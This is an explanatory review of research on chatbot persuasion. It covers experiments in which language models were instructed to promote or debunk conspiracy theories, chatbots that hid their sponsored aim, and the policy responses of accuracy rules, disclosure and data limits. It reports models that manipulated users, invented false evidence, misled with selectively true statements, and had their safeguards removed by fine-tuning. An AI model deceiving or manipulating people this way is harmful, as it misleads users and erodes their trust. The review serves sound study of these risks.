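The hidden persuader knew which side each person was on, but the experiment doesn't show how much that helped, because no group had a hidden persuader without this information. The persuader's main disadvantage was probably that it had few chances to persuade. The policy may have come up too rarely, or a few arguments in the middle of other conversations may not have been enough to change anyone's mind.

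Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to apply the effects of political conversations that people were paid to have directly to everyday use. The argument is less reassuring about shopping, where the chatbot that hid its aim still raised the share of sponsored choices by 13.8 points compared with the neutral chat. Those shoppers had asked for a recommendation, and most people probably care less about which of five books to read than about economic policy.

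## The same method used to spread conspiracy beliefs, and what limited it

A model can respond to a person's own reasons for a belief without telling the truth. The 2024 debunking dialogues lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of dialogue could also raise belief in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Most of the models were about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them.

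### One method, two instructions

The procedure was much like that of the 2024 study, but participants named a theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued, so it had room to rise or fall.

A computer then assigned half of them to a model that promoted the theory and half to one that debunked it. As before, the model received the person's description of the theory before it replied. Suppose someone wrote that the moon landings might be fake because the flag seemed to wave, but doubted that so many people could have kept the secret. A model promoting the theory could build on the point about the flag and try to remove the doubt about secrecy from its first reply.

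The instructions for promoting and debunking conspiracy beliefs differed only in which way the model should argue. In every experiment except the third, they allowed the model to invent evidence, even when it was debunking. Participants sent four or five messages on average.

Every model received the person's views, so the experiments can't show how much the tailoring contributed in either direction. They also had no control conversation, but that matters less here because any general drift in people's ratings would have affected both groups alike and can't explain why their beliefs moved apart.

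### Belief moved both ways

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had fine-tuned not to refuse requests, and the second used ordinary GPT-4o. By a rough calculation from the published comparisons, promoting a theory raised belief by about 14 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. There was no detectable difference in size between the promoting and debunking effects in either experiment. OpenAI's standard safeguards for GPT-4o evidently did little to prevent this use.

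The fourth experiment used four newer models with their developers' default safeguards. This table shows what happened when the team told them to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
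| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them. Among the three models that usually followed instructions, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but promoting a conspiracy theory evidently doesn't require constant lying.

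The truth might have more of an advantage with people who are surer of their views. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Advisers did better arguing for right answers than wrong ones only when people were already confident in their own answers. The participants in the conspiracy experiments were unsure by design, so we don't know whether a model could talk someone into a theory they firmly reject.

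### Large changes, trust and posts

Debunking produced more very large belief changes, such as those of 40 points or more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially. Part of the difference could come from the scale, though, because participants in the third experiment started at about 57 on average, which left more room for a 40-point fall than for a 40-point rise.

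The article is inconsistent about how people judged the AI. Its abstract reports that people rated the model promoting conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one debunking them, and trusted AI more after talking to it. But in an analysis that pools all four experiments and excludes conversations where the model didn't follow its instructions, people rated the debunking model about a quarter of a standard deviation higher and trusted AI slightly more after talking to it. Neither result suggests that being misled made people think much less of the AI.

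Debunking and promotion differed most clearly in their effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by just under 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. For Gemini, the rise was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance.

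Costello and colleagues report that debunking changed posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but that figure includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to promote the theory. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about three to one. The team thinks people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. That caution may slow the spread of a false belief, but it doesn't protect the person who talked to the chatbot from believing it.

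### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment repeated the second, except that the prompt required GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points (interval 2.5 to 6.6), about a third of the earlier effect. Debunking worked as well as before.

Some of the reduction came from the 14.8 percent of promoting conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points across these conversations. In the rest, where it did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 8 points, by a rough calculation. That is 57 percent of the effect of the model without safeguards and 64 percent of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o.

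The team compared separate experiments here rather than randomly assigning people to a model with or without the accuracy instruction. Participants in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average. But debunking was about equally effective in all three experiments, so a difference between the samples probably isn't the main explanation.

A propagandist would leave the instruction out. To protect people, the model's developer would have to build the same constraint into the model, so that whoever writes the system prompt can't remove it.

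### How true statements mislead

GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories under the accuracy instruction because it could use true statements to argue for a false conclusion. For example, the 9/11 claim that burning jet fuel can't melt steel beams is true, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know that steel weakens long before it melts. A fact-checker checking each statement in such an argument might find no errors.

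Costello and colleagues use the word "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways AI can deceive, calls it "pragmatic distortion" and lists framing, selective emphasis and implication among its methods. Among the conversations in which the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

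Jones and colleagues found much less of this. Their advisers made misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Few facts point to the wrong answer to a physics question, but decades of interest in the Kennedy assassination have turned up plenty of odd but true details. The researchers also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations, and a regulator who tried to ban true but misleading statements would have the same trouble identifying them.

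### Correction and refusal

After each conversation promoting a conspiracy, participants read that the AI might have given them false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and was told to rebut each false claim. Belief typically fell below its starting level, so in the first two experiments the correction removed more than the 12 to 14 points that promotion had added. In the fourth experiment, people whose first conversation was a debunking also had this second one, and the effect of the debunking remained, so the correction doesn't just reverse whatever the previous chatbot argued.

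These were ideal conditions for a correction, because it came immediately and the second model had full information about what the first had said and why. Someone misled outside a study may never learn that they were misled.

The team had to correct participants before they left, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months after the contest between AI and expert debaters, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the effects of the original debunking dialogues hadn't faded after two months, so it is hard to guess whether conspiracy beliefs promoted by AI would fade or last.

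When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. This is the most encouraging result, because it prevented most of the harm. Developers can make a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models show that they don't always do so. A propagandist can choose whichever model complies, and FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

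### Limiting data or limiting claims

Lawmakers worried about personalised persuasion have often tried to limit the use of personal data. The European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising expresses concern about targeting based on "observed and inferred personal data". According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, online political advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the person and the person gave separate and explicit consent. According to the European Parliament's *Greater transparency in paid political advertising*, they also can't build profiles from special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and political opinion. Osborne Clarke notes that the regulation doesn't cover what the ads claim. It also doesn't govern chatbots.

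Similar limits on chatbots would leave most of their persuasive effect intact. In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model personal information in advance added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, so banning this completely would have made the conversations only about 5 percent less persuasive. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts thought that personal data might help more in longer conversations, because a model has more room to use it. The later result gives little support to that idea.

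To hold a conversation, a chatbot also has to use what people type. In a political chat, much of that is political opinion, so a rule against using it would prevent the model from replying.

None of this proves that chatbots persuade by answering people's own reasons, since a good general argument might work just as well. But the case for regulating claims doesn't depend on that, because a false claim can do harm in either kind of argument.

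In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle (2025) finds some reassurance in how little personalisation adds to persuasion, but says that researchers and policymakers urgently need to address false claims. In the two large political studies she reviews, by Hackenburg's and Lin's teams, false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.

People don't seem able to protect themselves by spotting the falsehoods. In the contest with expert debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy these systems. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust an AI that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answer after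 each conversation. Those who saw the answers followed its advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for an AI that was always right. Without the answers, which voters rarely get to see, the two AIs were about equally persuasive.

Accuracy rules could improve chatbots' answers even when nobody has told them to mislead. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, sometimes after it had already published on them.

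### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

A government could also require chatbots to disclose what they are or what they are trying to do. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such disclosures on 1,500 UK adults. It used 60 issues and the fact-heavy prompt from the large British study, and presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign.

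The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label added almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would defend and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

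Revealing the instructions removed about half of the effect, or nearly 7 points. That is about 16 times what personal information added in the original study, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen issues on which people had proved easy to persuade.

Simply warning people about the chatbot's aim had no clear effect in *Just the facts* or in the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Perhaps people become wary when they learn that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell whether this is the reason, because they tested the notice only as a whole.

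This kind of disclosure would probably weaken an honest vaccination campaign as well as a dishonest one, whereas telling GPT-4o to be accurate did not weaken its debunking. Disclosure also relies on the campaign to report its instructions truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### What profiles are still good for

Still, a good argument for limiting personal data is that a persuader can use a profile to decide whom to approach and what to show them, even if the profile barely improves the conversation.

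MIT News describes experiments from 2022 whose first phase tested video ads about immigration and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. The researchers used the results to decide which existing ad to show to whom. On immigration, this was more than twice as persuasive as showing everyone the best ad, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting*. The advantage was greatest when the researchers matched ads to people on just one trait. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) warns policymakers that AI can now also generate personality-matched political ads automatically and on a large scale.

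The conspiracy experiments also suggest that targeting the right people would make AI more persuasive. Costello and colleagues estimated how much each person's belief would differ depending on whether the AI promoted or debunked the conspiracy. This gap averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age, race, religiosity and political identification made no reliable difference, so an ordinary demographic profile would have been a poor guide to who was persuadable.

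A propagandist would also have to find people who were unsure about a theory. The team did this with a survey. Jake Teeny, who worked on the personality-matched ads with Matz, told Kellogg Insight that chat histories can reveal people's private thoughts and feelings. According to the same article, AI is for now more useful for targeting people with ads than for personalising messages.

Assistant memory makes it harder to separate what people say in a chat from the data in a profile. If someone tells a chatbot that the moon landings might be fake, the chatbot needs that remark to answer them. The remark becomes targeting data if the company stores it and a campaign later uses it to find people who distrust the government. Limits on storing and reusing chats could prevent that later use, but only a rule about the claims chatbots make would affect what the chatbot says in the original conversation.
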